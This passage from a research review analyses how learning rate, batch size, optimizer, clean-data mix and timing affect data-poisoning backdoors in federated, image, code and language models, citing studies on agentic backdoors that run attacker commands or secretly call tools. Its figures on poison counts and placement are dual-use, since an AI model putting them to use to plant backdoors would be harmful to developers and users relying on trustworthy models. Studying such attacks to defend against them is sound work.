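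In simulations of these equations with a very small network, a higher honest rate made the backdoor harder to learn. Raising the malicious rate helped the attacker only up to a point.

They then tested this on CIFAR-10 with the setup described earlier, using ordinary poisoning with false labels as the baseline attack. The next table shows how changing one of the honest clients' settings affected this attack. Attack success is the average over the 200 rounds of the attack at whichever malicious setting worked best, so the drops in the table remain even after the attacker has adjusted that setting. Lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack that success stays above 50%.

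| Change by honest clients | Fall in attack success | Fall in lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 13.2 points | Up to 79.8% |
| Momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 | 22.7 points | 62.8% |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 36.2 points | 97.1% |
| Passes over local data from 2 to 20 | 70.7 points | 100% |

Smaller batches and more passes have much the same effect here as a higher learning rate, because both increase the number of steps that honest clients take before the server averages the results. Each client has about 500 images. At a batch size of 64, two passes give 14 full-batch updates and twenty passes give 140. With two passes, cutting the batch size from 128 to 32 raises the number of updates from 6 to 30. These results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of batch size in ordinary training, where one program takes every step.

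Momentum had less effect than its values suggest. With a steady gradient, momentum of 0.99 eventually makes steps twenty times as large as momentum of 0.8. But the clients reset momentum every round, and over 14 updates the higher value moves the model only twice as far. In a regression across all the experiments, the honest clients' learning rate and the number of local passes were clearly linked to attack success, while momentum was not.

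### Can the attacker keep up?

Malicious clients can respond to a higher honest rate by raising their own. Lachnit and Karame list the malicious rate that worked best against each honest rate for four published attacks. Dividing one by the other shows how well each attack kept up:

| Attack | Best malicious rate ÷ honest rate, honest rate 0.05 | Same ratio, honest rate 0.5 | Fall in attack success |
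|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 2 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| FCBA | 2 | 1 | 32.3 points |
| DarkFed | 5 | 1 | 41.3 points |
| Chameleon | 10 | 0.5 | 51.8 points |

The attacks whose learning rate fell most relative to the honest clients' rate also lost the most success. A3FL, which could raise its rate tenfold along with the honest clients, was hardly affected. This matches the one-weight model's prediction, although four attacks are a small sample and Chameleon was not very sensitive to its own learning rate. Lachnit and Karame suggest an additional cause, that large steps act as regularization and lead honest clients to learn more general features.

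Once the attack ends, the malicious clients can no longer respond, so only honest training determines how long the backdoor survives. Raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 shortened the lifespan of all four backdoors by at least 87%. IBA, an attack that makes a separate trigger for each image, was an exception. At every honest rate, some malicious rate let it last for all 4,000 remaining rounds. Its triggers can partly fool a clean network, so honest training may have had little to erase.

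These findings are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues. In the language-model experiments, a higher learning rate enlarged both poisoned and clean training steps, and the short runs ended while the backdoor was still forming. In the federated experiments, the honest clients' learning rate rose, and the attacker could not always match it. Unlike Souly and colleagues, Lachnit and Karame did not count how many poisoned examples each setting required. A developer who trains on a single dataset cannot reproduce the federated result by raising the learning rate, because the increase would also apply to the poisoned examples.

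Honest clients' learning rate can also distort the evaluation of attacks. In the original A3FL experiments, this rate dropped to 0.002 as soon as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame held it at 0.02 instead, the backdoor's success rate after the attack fell by about 42% and its lifespan by up to 79%. Clean accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%.

### What the larger steps cost

On CIFAR-10, a learning rate of 0.2 for honest participants gave about the same clean accuracy as 0.05 and clearly improved resistance to the backdoor. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, however, raising the rate to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by up to 20.8 points. Momentum of 0.99 lowered clean accuracy by up to 10.8 points under the baseline attack, whereas changing the batch size or number of local passes lowered it by less than one point.

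Lachnit and Karame recommend a learning rate of 0.15, batches of 32 and ten local passes. They tested these settings, with no other defense, against attackers who tuned all their own settings in response. The Chameleon attack's success rate fell from 72.3% to 12.3%, and clean accuracy during the attack fell from 88.9% to 84.7%. A3FL still succeeded about 85% of the time while it was active, but its backdoor's lifespan fell from at least 1,000 rounds to 14. FCBA no longer planted a working backdoor, but it made the network useless during the attack, with clean accuracy of 11.6%, compared with 63.3% under the original settings.

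The researchers' settings more than triple the total training work needed to reach 80% accuracy. The researchers say that the settings add little or no computation, because the network reaches that accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But each client makes ten passes over its local data in every round it joins, instead of two, so reaching 80% accuracy takes 1,640 passes instead of 494.

### SGD and Adam

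Plain SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which could in principle help a network learn a rare trigger. Suppose a weight receives a gradient only when a poisoned example appears, in 1% of updates. Under SGD, it moves 1% as far as a weight that receives the same gradient at every update. Adam divides by the root-mean-square gradient, which for the rare weight is a tenth of the full gradient, so the rare weight moves 10% as far as the other one.

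Real networks should show a smaller advantage, because clean examples also produce gradients on most weights, which increases the number that Adam divides by. The calculation also applies to AdamW, a common choice for language models, which rescales gradients in the same way but handles weight decay separately. Razmi and colleagues may have seen such an effect in their private-training experiments, where models trained with SGD resisted a backdoor better than those trained with RMSProp, another optimizer that rescales steps. The clipping and noise in those experiments make it hard to isolate the optimizer's role.

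Large comparisons of backdoors have rarely covered the choice of optimizer. Truong and colleagues varied the network, trigger, poisoning strategy, dataset and regularizer, but not the optimizer. Wang and Zhao compared SGD with Adam in student models distilled from a backdoored teacher. They set Adam's learning rate a hundred times lower than SGD's so that both would take steps of about the same size. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, along with results for SGD at two higher learning rates.

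| Optimizer and rate for the teacher | Attack success, teacher | Attack success, student | Clean accuracy, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, 0.01 | 100% | 3.6% | 91.2% |
| SGD, 0.001 | 100% | 33.5% | 89.5% |
| SGD, 0.0001 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| Adam, 0.000001 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 85.7% |

At these small steps, the optimizer made little difference. On 50 classes of ImageNet, the order reversed for the student, where the attack succeeded 72.6% of the time with SGD and 76.3% with Adam. Wang and Zhao conclude that the optimizer has only a minor influence.

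That conclusion does not extend to the number of poisoned examples needed. The attacker poisoned 30% of the images and trained on them for 150 epochs, enough for the teacher to learn the backdoor almost perfectly under either optimizer. If a model trained with Adam could learn a trigger from half as many examples, this test would not show the difference. A fair comparison would use poison counts near the point where attack success starts to rise and tune each optimizer to the same clean accuracy.

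The learning rate affected the student much more than the teacher. A teacher trained at 0.01 had a perfect backdoor, but almost none of it transferred to the student, while nearly all of it transferred from a teacher trained at 0.0001. Wang and Zhao suggest that large steps create a backdoor separate from the network's ordinary behavior, whereas small steps blend it into the features the network uses for clean images. The student is trained only on clean images, so it can inherit only a backdoor that affects the teacher's outputs on them. A low learning rate may therefore make a trigger slower to learn but leave a backdoor that spreads more easily to other networks.

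## How do batch size and the mix of examples in a batch matter?

Training averages the gradients of all the examples in a batch before updating the weights, so a poisoned example counts for less in a larger batch. In the most direct test, raising the batch size from 1 to 32 nearly eliminated backdoors in models that summarize code. But much of that protection may come from leaving the learning rate unchanged, so a developer who retuned it could lose the benefit.

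### How grouping changes the number of updates

Each example in a batch of B has a weight of 1/B in the average gradient. Poisoned examples in the same batch add to each other's effect, but they all contribute to a single update. The table shows how many updates about 1,000 poisoned texts would influence in batches of 1,024 examples.

| Share of the batch that is poisoned | Poisoned texts per batch | Updates influenced |
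|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 102 | About 10 |
| 25% | 256 | About 4 |
| 50% | 512 | About 2 |

In every row, the poisoned share times the number of updates is about 1. So if each poisoned text always changed the weights by the same amount, grouping would make no difference.

Real training can differ from this because each update builds on the last. Suppose an update at 10% density strengthens the network's response to the trigger by 10%, and one at 50% density strengthens it by 50%. Ten of the smaller updates multiply the response by 2.6, and two of the larger ones multiply it by 2.25.

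Adam can widen the gap because it rescales steps. A weight that only poisoned texts use may move about as far in an update with 102 of them in the batch as in one with 512, so ten updates with 102 would move it about five times as far as two updates with 512.

### Dense batches in Pythia

Souly and colleagues varied how poisoned texts were grouped into batches. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B from the halfway point of its original run, using batches of 1,024 texts and the language-switching backdoor. Poisoned texts made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and they inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

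When the share of poisoned texts in each poisoned batch was fixed, the model needed about the same number of poisoned texts whether the poisoned batches came one after another or had four clean batches between them. When that share was higher, the model needed more poisoned texts in total to reach the same attack success.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of "sequential gradient steps" on poisoned data to learn a backdoor, a hypothesis they leave for further study. The steps don't have to be consecutive, since clean batches in between barely hindered learning of the backdoor. The idea is that the model must update on poisoned data enough times, each time starting from weights that earlier updates have changed.

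Souly and colleagues found that models needed slightly fewer updates to learn a backdoor when batches had a higher share of poisoned texts. If only the number of poisoned texts mattered, raising that share from 10% to 50% would cut the number of updates needed to a fifth. The small reduction they found is closer to the zero reduction we would expect if only the number of updates mattered. Pythia is trained with Adam, whose rescaling of gradients may be part of the reason.

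Batches made up entirely of poisoned texts were especially inefficient. The model needed about four of them, or roughly 4,100 texts, to reach a high success rate. GPT-3.5-turbo learned the same kind of language switch from fewer than 100 examples in batches of one, but the models and training methods differ too much for a close comparison.

The density of poisoned documents within a batch probably matters little in a realistic attack on pretraining, because a few hundred poisoned documents scattered among millions of clean ones would seldom share a batch. In runs where 0.1% to 5% of the training data was poisoned, attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had seen.

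### Batch size in code-summarizing models

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied the batch size. The study fine-tuned three pretrained models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, to describe Java functions in a sentence. Each poisoned function contained a trigger, an extra line that did not affect what the code did, and the attacker's sentence replaced the function's description. The trigger was either identical every time, varied according to a template, or written by a language model to suit the function.

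The researchers trained on 10,000 functions for ten epochs, with batch sizes from 1 to 32 and poisoning rates from 0.01% to 10%. Smaller batches consistently gave higher attack success. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, average attack success across all models and triggers fell from above 80% at batch size 1 to below 5% at batch size 32.

Summary quality also fell. Wang and colleagues measured it with BLEU-4, which scores the overlap between a model's summary and a human-written one. With clean data and a batch size of 1, the models scored between 18.3 and 19.3. At batch size 32, CodeT5 and CodeT5+ stayed above 17, but PLBART dropped to 2.7, so it had largely failed to learn the task.

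PLBART's failure explains only part of the drop in attack success. The average across all three models was below 5% at batch size 32, so the other two averaged below 7.5% even if PLBART's backdoors never worked. Backdoors in those two models mostly stopped working, though the models kept most of their summary quality.

### Fewer updates or weaker ones?

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the effect of batch size. With larger batches, fewer updates involve poison, and clean examples dilute each of those updates. In their illustration, 10 of 10,000 examples are poisoned (0.1%). At batch size 1, each epoch has ten updates on poison alone. At batch size 2, they write, between five and ten updates involve poison.

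With random shuffling, it would almost always be ten. Two of the ten poisoned examples would land in the same pair in fewer than one epoch in 200. Even at batch size 32, collisions are rare:

| Over ten epochs, with 10 poisoned functions | Batch size 1 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|
| All updates | 100,000 | About 3,130 |
| Updates that include poison | 100 | About 99 |
| Weight of each poisoned function in its update | 1 | 1/32 |

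The number of poisoned updates hardly changes, but the backdoor nearly disappears. The hypothesis of Souly and colleagues does not explain this result if all updates containing poison count equally. Dilution explains it better. Grouping would matter more at a poisoning rate of 10%, where a batch of 32 would average about three poisoned functions.

The experiments with different numbers of epochs fit the hypothesis better, because each extra epoch adds updates on poisoned examples without lowering their share of the training data. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, or five poisoned functions, average attack success on CodeT5 and PLBART stayed below 0.01% for the first three epochs, then rose sharply. At 0.1%, most backdoors were near full strength after four epochs. At 5%, attack success exceeded 99% after one epoch.

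More epochs could also weaken the backdoor. With five poisoned functions and the identical trigger line, attack success on CodeT5+ fell from over 90% at epoch 4 to about 25% at epoch 10. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model began to memorize the five functions whole and so failed to recognize the trigger in new code. That is plausible with so few examples, but they did not test it separately.

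### The unchanged learning rate

Wang and colleagues list the learning rate among the factors they did not study, so they appear to have used 0.00005 at every batch size. This makes their result hard to interpret. Under plain SGD, 32 updates on single examples move the weights by the learning rate times the sum of the 32 gradients, provided the gradients change little between updates. One update on all 32 examples moves the weights only 1/32 as far, so raising the batch size from 1 to 32 is much like cutting the learning rate 32-fold.

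The reduction should be smaller with Adam. A weight that only rare poisoned examples use would move about 1/√32, or 18%, as far, based on the calculation in the discussion of optimizers. In either case, raising the learning rate by a suitable amount would restore the poison's effect.

A smaller effective learning rate could easily account for the lost backdoors. At batch size 1, the success rate of most of them rose from zero to above 80% as the attacker increased the number of poisoned functions from three to nine, so ten were only just enough. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate sixteenfold, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 4.5 times as many poisoned examples. If the requirement rose by a similar factor here, ten poisoned functions would be far too few.

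CodeT5 and CodeT5+ could still have had too little training, even though they kept most of their summary quality. In Zhu and colleagues' moderate-fitting experiments, light training suppressed some backdoors and reduced accuracy only modestly. PLBART's collapse is a more obvious sign of too little training.

Developers normally retune the learning rate when they change the batch size. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) explain that large batches need higher rates to compensate for taking fewer steps. They tuned the settings of a small GPT-2 model separately at batch sizes of 1 and 512 and reached a similar lowest loss with both. They found that Adam's memory of past gradients should cover a fixed amount of text rather than a fixed number of updates. They also repeated an earlier experiment in which small batches had performed poorly and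 traced the poor performance to incomplete tuning.

Their experiments did not involve backdoors, but the same problem could affect the code study. Wang and colleagues recommend larger batches as a simple precaution. But a developer who followed this advice and then raised the learning rate to recover summary quality might also bring back the backdoor.

Changing the batch size can also change the share of training spent in warm-up, the period at the start when the learning rate rises from near zero. The code study used 200 warm-up updates by default. If that number stayed fixed, warm-up took up 0.2% of training at batch size 1 and about 6% at batch size 32. In *Bag of Tricks for Backdoor Learning*, Hou, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested batch size, warm-up and eight other training choices with a weak clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. Well-chosen warm-up settings improved the attack by 22% for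 one trigger pattern and 6% for another.

The Pythia density experiments largely avoid this problem because they used a batch size of 1,024 throughout. They show that grouping matters when batches contain many poisoned examples. The code study does not settle whether batch size matters once a developer has retuned everything else.

### Larger batches can help the attacker

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) varied the batch size from 128 to 512 when training self-supervised image models on CIFAR-10. The largest batches generally raised both attack success and clean accuracy. At 256 and below, the trend depended on the training method.

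Batch size has an additional role in one of these methods, SimCLR, which trains the network to tell each image apart from the others in its batch. A larger batch gives the network more images to compare, which may strengthen everything it learns, including the backdoor. The other two methods, BYOL and SimSiam, do not compare an image with others in its batch.

Larger batches may also help a language model retain what it has learned. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented people and events into the training data of OLMo, an open language model. Each time the model trained on a passage, it became more likely to output the passage's facts. This gain faded with further training, and it faded faster with batches of 128 than with batches of 2,048. If triggers behave like invented facts,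 a model trained with small batches could learn a backdoor faster but also lose it faster.

### Clean examples around a fixed amount of poison

Adding clean data lowers the share of poisoned examples in each batch and spreads the same poisoned examples over more updates. *SilentCall* (2026) tested this effect in 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open language model. The backdoor made the model secretly call a software tool while acting as an agent. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones.

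No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, whatever the amount of clean data. Even 750 were not enough when they made up 49% of the dataset. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and it had no steady relationship with the poisoned share of the dataset. The model learned from the clean examples to behave normally when the trigger was absent, so an attacker who added more poisoned than clean data risked backdoor behavior that appeared without the trigger.

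This pattern had a limit in the code study. With 20 poisoned functions and a batch size of 1, the identical trigger line worked on CodeT5 82.9% of the time in a dataset of 300,000 functions, but only 2.2% of the time in the full set of 454,451. The best result for any model and trigger in the full set was 14.1%. Wang and colleagues count this as a successful backdoor. The effect is real, since a clean model would almost never write the attacker's sentence by chance, but it is weak. A fixed number of poisoned examples can apparently become too diluted to work reliably, at least when that number is close to the minimum needed.

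### Less than one poisoned example per batch

Some attacks create poisoned images during training, one batch at a time. In a batch of 100, a 5% poisoning rate means five images, but a 0.3% rate means 0.3 of an image. Rounding down would remove the poison, and rounding up to one image would more than triple the rate.

Tajalli and colleagues used a fix for low poisoning rates from BackdoorBench, a standard collection of attack and defense code. When the poisoning rate times the batch size is below one, the fix puts a single poisoned image into only some of the batches, so that the overall rate is right on average. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, 30% of batches get a poisoned image on CIFAR-100, where the batch size was 100, and 6% do on Imagenette, where it was 20.

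They chose their batch sizes partly so that 5% of each batch would be a whole number of images. This works for the batches of 100 on CIFAR-100 and 20 on Imagenette, but 5% of the 64-image batches they used on Tiny-ImageNet is 3.2 images. A single poisoned image also has five times as much weight in its update on Imagenette as on CIFAR-100, so the same poisoning rate can expose the network to the trigger quite differently on different datasets.

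## When in a training run do poisoned examples do most?

Poisoned examples have the most effect when the learning rate is still high and little clean training remains, so the most dangerous point in a run depends on how the learning rate changes. Their timing can matter more than their share of the data. In the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor even when the amount of clean text increased more than twentyfold.

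### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after the trigger, so they measured it by the rise in perplexity, a score that is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, but 100 documents were not enough at any size.

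Larger models usually train on more text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, so the same 250 documents made up a much smaller share of their data:

| Model | Training text | Share made up by 250 documents | Average gap between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 1 billion tokens |

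The largest model did not need many more poisoned documents even though it trained on more clean text, which suggests that clean text does not steadily erase what each poisoned document taught. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could hide some dilution. But when the researchers trained the two smaller sizes on half or twice the usual amount of text, that also made little difference. This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it rarely counteracts the backdoor directly.

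Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The S-shaped curve that Souly and colleagues fitted for GPT-3.5-turbo has the equation

attack success = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the number of training examples and k the number of poisoned ones. Solving for k shows that raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the poison needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The researchers warn that small changes to the data could produce a different equation.

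Dilution does matter for memorized text. *Hubble* (2025) inserted passages such as biographies into the training data of models with one or eight billion weights, and found that a model memorizes a password better when it appears once in a small corpus than once in a large one. A password that appears once is never reinforced, whereas hundreds of poisoned documents all reinforce the same rule.

### Harder behaviors and later training

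Gibberish is easy to learn, so 250 poisoned documents is not a universal threshold. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder behavior, in which a model working as a software agent runs a command chosen by the attacker. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded at any of three model sizes. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers tested the models after further clean training had turned them into agents, so the failures may partly reflect forgetting.

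Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already tested whether pretraining poison survives such later stages in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned at random positions. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them on good answers and on preferences between pairs of answers. Three of the four attacks survived. Two of these made the model respond to a trigger, one by producing gibberish and the other by repeating the user's prompt. The third needed no trigger and biased the model toward certain products or false claims. The fourth attack, a backdoor for obeying harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

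The gibberish attack clearly persisted at poisoning rates of 0.001% (a million tokens) and above, but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues' threshold of between 100 and 250 documents is about 170,000 to 420,000 tokens, which falls between those two amounts. Neither study shows which poisoned documents were responsible for the effect, because random placement puts some in every part of the run. With 250 documents, about 25 fall in the last tenth of training.

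### When clean data strengthens a trigger

Clean data can help a backdoor spread to classes that were not poisoned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a small network on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label "7", along with correctly labeled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch made the network misread 9.8% of new examples of those last four digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

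On new digits from 0 to 4, the patch worked almost every time with or without the clean images, so the clean images mainly extended the backdoor to other digits. Without them, the training data fit two possibilities equally well: the label "7" could go with the patch or with the digits 0 to 4 themselves. Clean examples of the same digits rule out the second possibility.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the behavior that carries over to new kinds of input is

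L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The number q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect how strongly regularization discourages the model from relying on the task and on the trigger. With the values they use for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and q = 1, the formula gives:

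| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.06 |

Once similar clean data is plentiful, the last term almost disappears and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Pretraining always supplies plenty of clean text, which could partly explain why Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor is nearly constant.

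The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The poisoned examples were 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael, written by a copy of the model instructed to answer only in German. Training on these lists alone never made the model answer Michael in German. Adding 100,000 clean lists for other users made it do so 72% of the time, but replacing all the clean lists with general instruction data brought the rate back to zero. Even with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the trigger. At very low poisoning rates, with less than one poisoned example per batch on average, adding more clean data weakened the effect.

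### Early and late in pretraining

The Pythia-6.9B test described earlier also tests timing directly, because it resumed training from copies of the model saved at updates 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the original 143,000. Souly and colleagues also ran the test with all three copies at the same fixed learning rate, the lowest in the original run, and each copy again reached high attack success after about four poisoned batches. The last copy had trained on four times as much clean text as the first but was neither more nor less susceptible.

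This experiment measures how quickly a backdoor forms, not how much of it would remain at the end of pretraining. The earliest copy still had 108,000 clean updates left in the original run. That copy was already a quarter of the way through training, so the result does not cover the beginning.

A backdoor planted earlier in training might be harder to notice, though also weaker. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

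A study of protein models suggests that poisoned examples have much less effect near the start of training. In *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026) pretrained two kinds of model that generate protein sequences, each with 300 million weights. One poisoning schedule kept the rate at 1% throughout, and the other started low and rose to 0.1% by the end. The table shows how many poisoned examples the models had seen when the backdoor first worked more than half the time.

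| Model | Constant poisoning rate | Rising poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| ProGen2 | About 5,000 | 200 to 700 |
| ProtGPT2 | 7,500 to 12,500 | 700 to 1,000 |

Koilakos and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Under the rising schedule, the models had trained for longer before most of the poison appeared, and it appeared shortly before each test. The first reason fits the Pythia result if a model must learn the basics of its data before it can learn a trigger efficiently, since even the earliest Pythia copy had already learned those basics. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two schedules also used different poisoning rates and the researchers tested the models at more closely spaced points under the rising one.

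### Poison at the start or end of fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also varied the position of the poison when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when the requests contained the trigger. They spread the poisoned examples evenly through training, or put them all at the start or all at the end. The model saw 1,000 or 10,000 examples once each, in batches of 32. Each poisoned example came with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal.

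With a constant learning rate, evenly spread poison worked best, though poison at the end was similarly effective if there were at least 100 poisoned examples. When the learning rate fell steadily during the run, evenly spread poison worked about as well as it had with a constant rate, but poison at the end did poorly.

The size of the updates explains the difference. Suppose 100 poisoned examples and their 100 counterparts take up the first or last 2% of a run of 10,000 examples, and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. The table shows the sum of the learning rates at which the model sees the poisoned examples, with the starting rate set to 1.

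| Position of the poison | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 100 | 50 |
| First 2% | 100 | 99 |
| Last 2% | 100 | 1 |

With the falling learning rate, 100 poisoned examples at the end of the run have about as much effect as one trained on at the full rate. Poisoned examples spread evenly through the run lose only half their effect.

Evenly spread poison also affects more updates. In the same run, 100 scattered examples would fall in about 86 different batches, whereas a block at the start or end would fill only six or seven. The Pythia experiments on batch density suggested that a model may need to update on poison a certain number of times.

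### Adding forgetting to the calculation

The table also gives early poison a high score under the falling rate, although Souly and colleagues found it mostly ineffective. It leaves out the clean training that follows. A rough way to include this is

effect at the end = learning rate at time t × e^(−k × learning rate still to come)

Time runs from 0 to 1, the "learning rate still to come" is the area under the rest of the schedule, and k measures how strongly clean training overwrites the backdoor. With an invented value of k = 10, a single poisoned example has these effects:

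| When the model sees it | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| Halfway | 0.007 | 0.14 |
| 70% of the way | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 90% of the way | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 99% of the way | 0.90 | 0.01 |

With a constant learning rate, poisoned examples always have more effect the later they appear. With the falling rate, their effect peaks at t = 1 − 1/√k, which is 68% of the way through training when k is 10. A larger k means stronger forgetting and moves the peak later. If k is 1 or less, clean training overwrites so little that poisoned examples have the most effect at the start.

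### Twenty examples at the start

One of Souly and colleagues' results does not fit this account. They report that 20 poisoned examples were enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, even with a constant learning rate. Yet in their figure captions, they describe early poison as mostly ineffective. If the 20 poisoned examples came first in a run of 10,000, nearly 10,000 harmless examples would follow. When the researchers continued clean training for 100,000 examples, attack success fell almost to zero. The two descriptions of early poison are hard to reconcile, although a backdoor that only partly survived might fit both.

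Souly and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the order of training, because training on harmless examples first makes a model harder to backdoor, but training on them later does not fully remove a backdoor the model has learned. In support of this, they found that late poisoning needed fewer poisoned examples after about 1,000 harmless examples than after 10,000. They say they have no good explanation for why harmless training has this effect.

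Momentum may contribute if the optimizer uses it, as Adam does. Twenty poisoned examples and their counterparts fill little more than one batch. With a typical momentum of 0.9, an update applies only a tenth of the newest gradient's total effect, and later updates apply the rest. Examples at the very end of training would therefore lose most of their effect. This could explain why 20 late examples failed and 100 succeeded, but not why the amount of earlier harmless training mattered.

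### Late stages of pretraining

Developers now often finish pretraining with a stage that gives more weight to high-quality data. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows whether poison persists differently in such stages. Experiments with ordinary data give some indication and broadly agree with the calculation above.

*Straight to Zero* (2025) tested finished language models on the batches they had trained on. Models with a constant learning rate fitted the last batches especially well. When the rate fell linearly to zero, the models best fitted batches from slightly before the end of training.

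*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) inserted the same high-quality data into different tenths of a run. The data helped most in the part of the run whose batches the finished model fitted best, which can be well before the end if the learning rate drops in steps. With the AdamW optimizer, the best place depends on how long the weights retain past updates. They retain them for roughly 1/(learning rate × weight decay) updates, or 10,000 for a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1.

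The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tested extra curated data in the last 10% of training under two learning-rate schedules. The data helped when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then fell. It slightly lowered scores under a cosine schedule, which reduces the rate gradually over the whole run. The report suggests that the rate under the cosine schedule was by then too low for the model to adapt.

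If poisoned documents behave like other data, a schedule that makes late curated data more useful would also make late poison more dangerous. An attacker would first have to get poison into the curated data, which is probably harder than getting it into a web crawl. *Hubble* recommends placing sensitive data early in training, because its models could forget text that did not appear again. A developer might also place untrusted web text early, but this seems untested as a defense against backdoor triggers.

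Susceptibility to other kinds of poisoning also changes during pretraining. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the relation between the poisoning rate and the decline in general language quality shifted steadily as a model trained. The paper did not measure backdoors.

### Repeated passes over the same poison

In fine-tuning, models often see each example several times, so a poisoned example can affect training early and late. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) studied how a backdoor passes from a teacher model to a student. With only ten poisoned examples, attack success in a student with three billion weights was near zero after eight epochs but about 67% after sixteen. In a student with seven billion weights, it rose to 27%, with most of the increase in the last two epochs. Ten poisoned examples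 would therefore have seemed harmless to a developer who tested either student after eight epochs.

Repeated passes over poisoned data eventually stop making the attack more successful. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the written reasoning that models learn from, and found that attack success rose sharply, then leveled off around the third or fourth epoch. Benchmark scores improved over the same period, so stopping early enough to avoid the attack would also have meant losing some of that improvement.

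### The order of clean examples

The order of training examples can affect a model even when every example is clean. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker who controls only this order can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tested a milder version that rearranged 75 to 100 examples at the start of training. Accuracy was about 1.6% lower after the second epoch, though the model continued to learn.

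These attacks require control of the training program or the system that feeds it data. Someone who only plants documents on the web cannot choose when a model will train on them, so Zhang et al. and Hu et al. both assume that the documents fall at random positions in the training order. Developers choose that order, so they can change how much the same poisoned documents affect the model without knowing the documents are there.

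## Do flat minima help or hurt?

How long a backdoor lasts may depend on how sensitive the network is to small changes in its weights. Training usually ends near a minimum, a setting of the weights at which the loss is low. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights shift slightly, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Networks in flat minima often do better on new data, so some developers train for flatness.

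Flatness does not reliably protect against backdoors. Training for flatness on clean data removes backdoors well, but on poisoned data it can make a network respond more strongly to the trigger.

### Two measures of sharpness

One measure is the largest rise in the training loss L within a small distance ρ of the weights w:

sharpness = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of [L(w + ε) − L(w)]

The other is λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which gives the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for a small ρ the two are closely related:

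sharpness ≈ ½ × ρ² × λ_max

Both measures can change without any change in the network's behavior. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². At any minimum, λ_max is a² + b². This is 2 when both weights are 1, and about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the two networks compute the same function. Weight decay can also make a network with normalization layers look sharper without changing its output, because halving all the weights in such a layer can quadruple the curvature.

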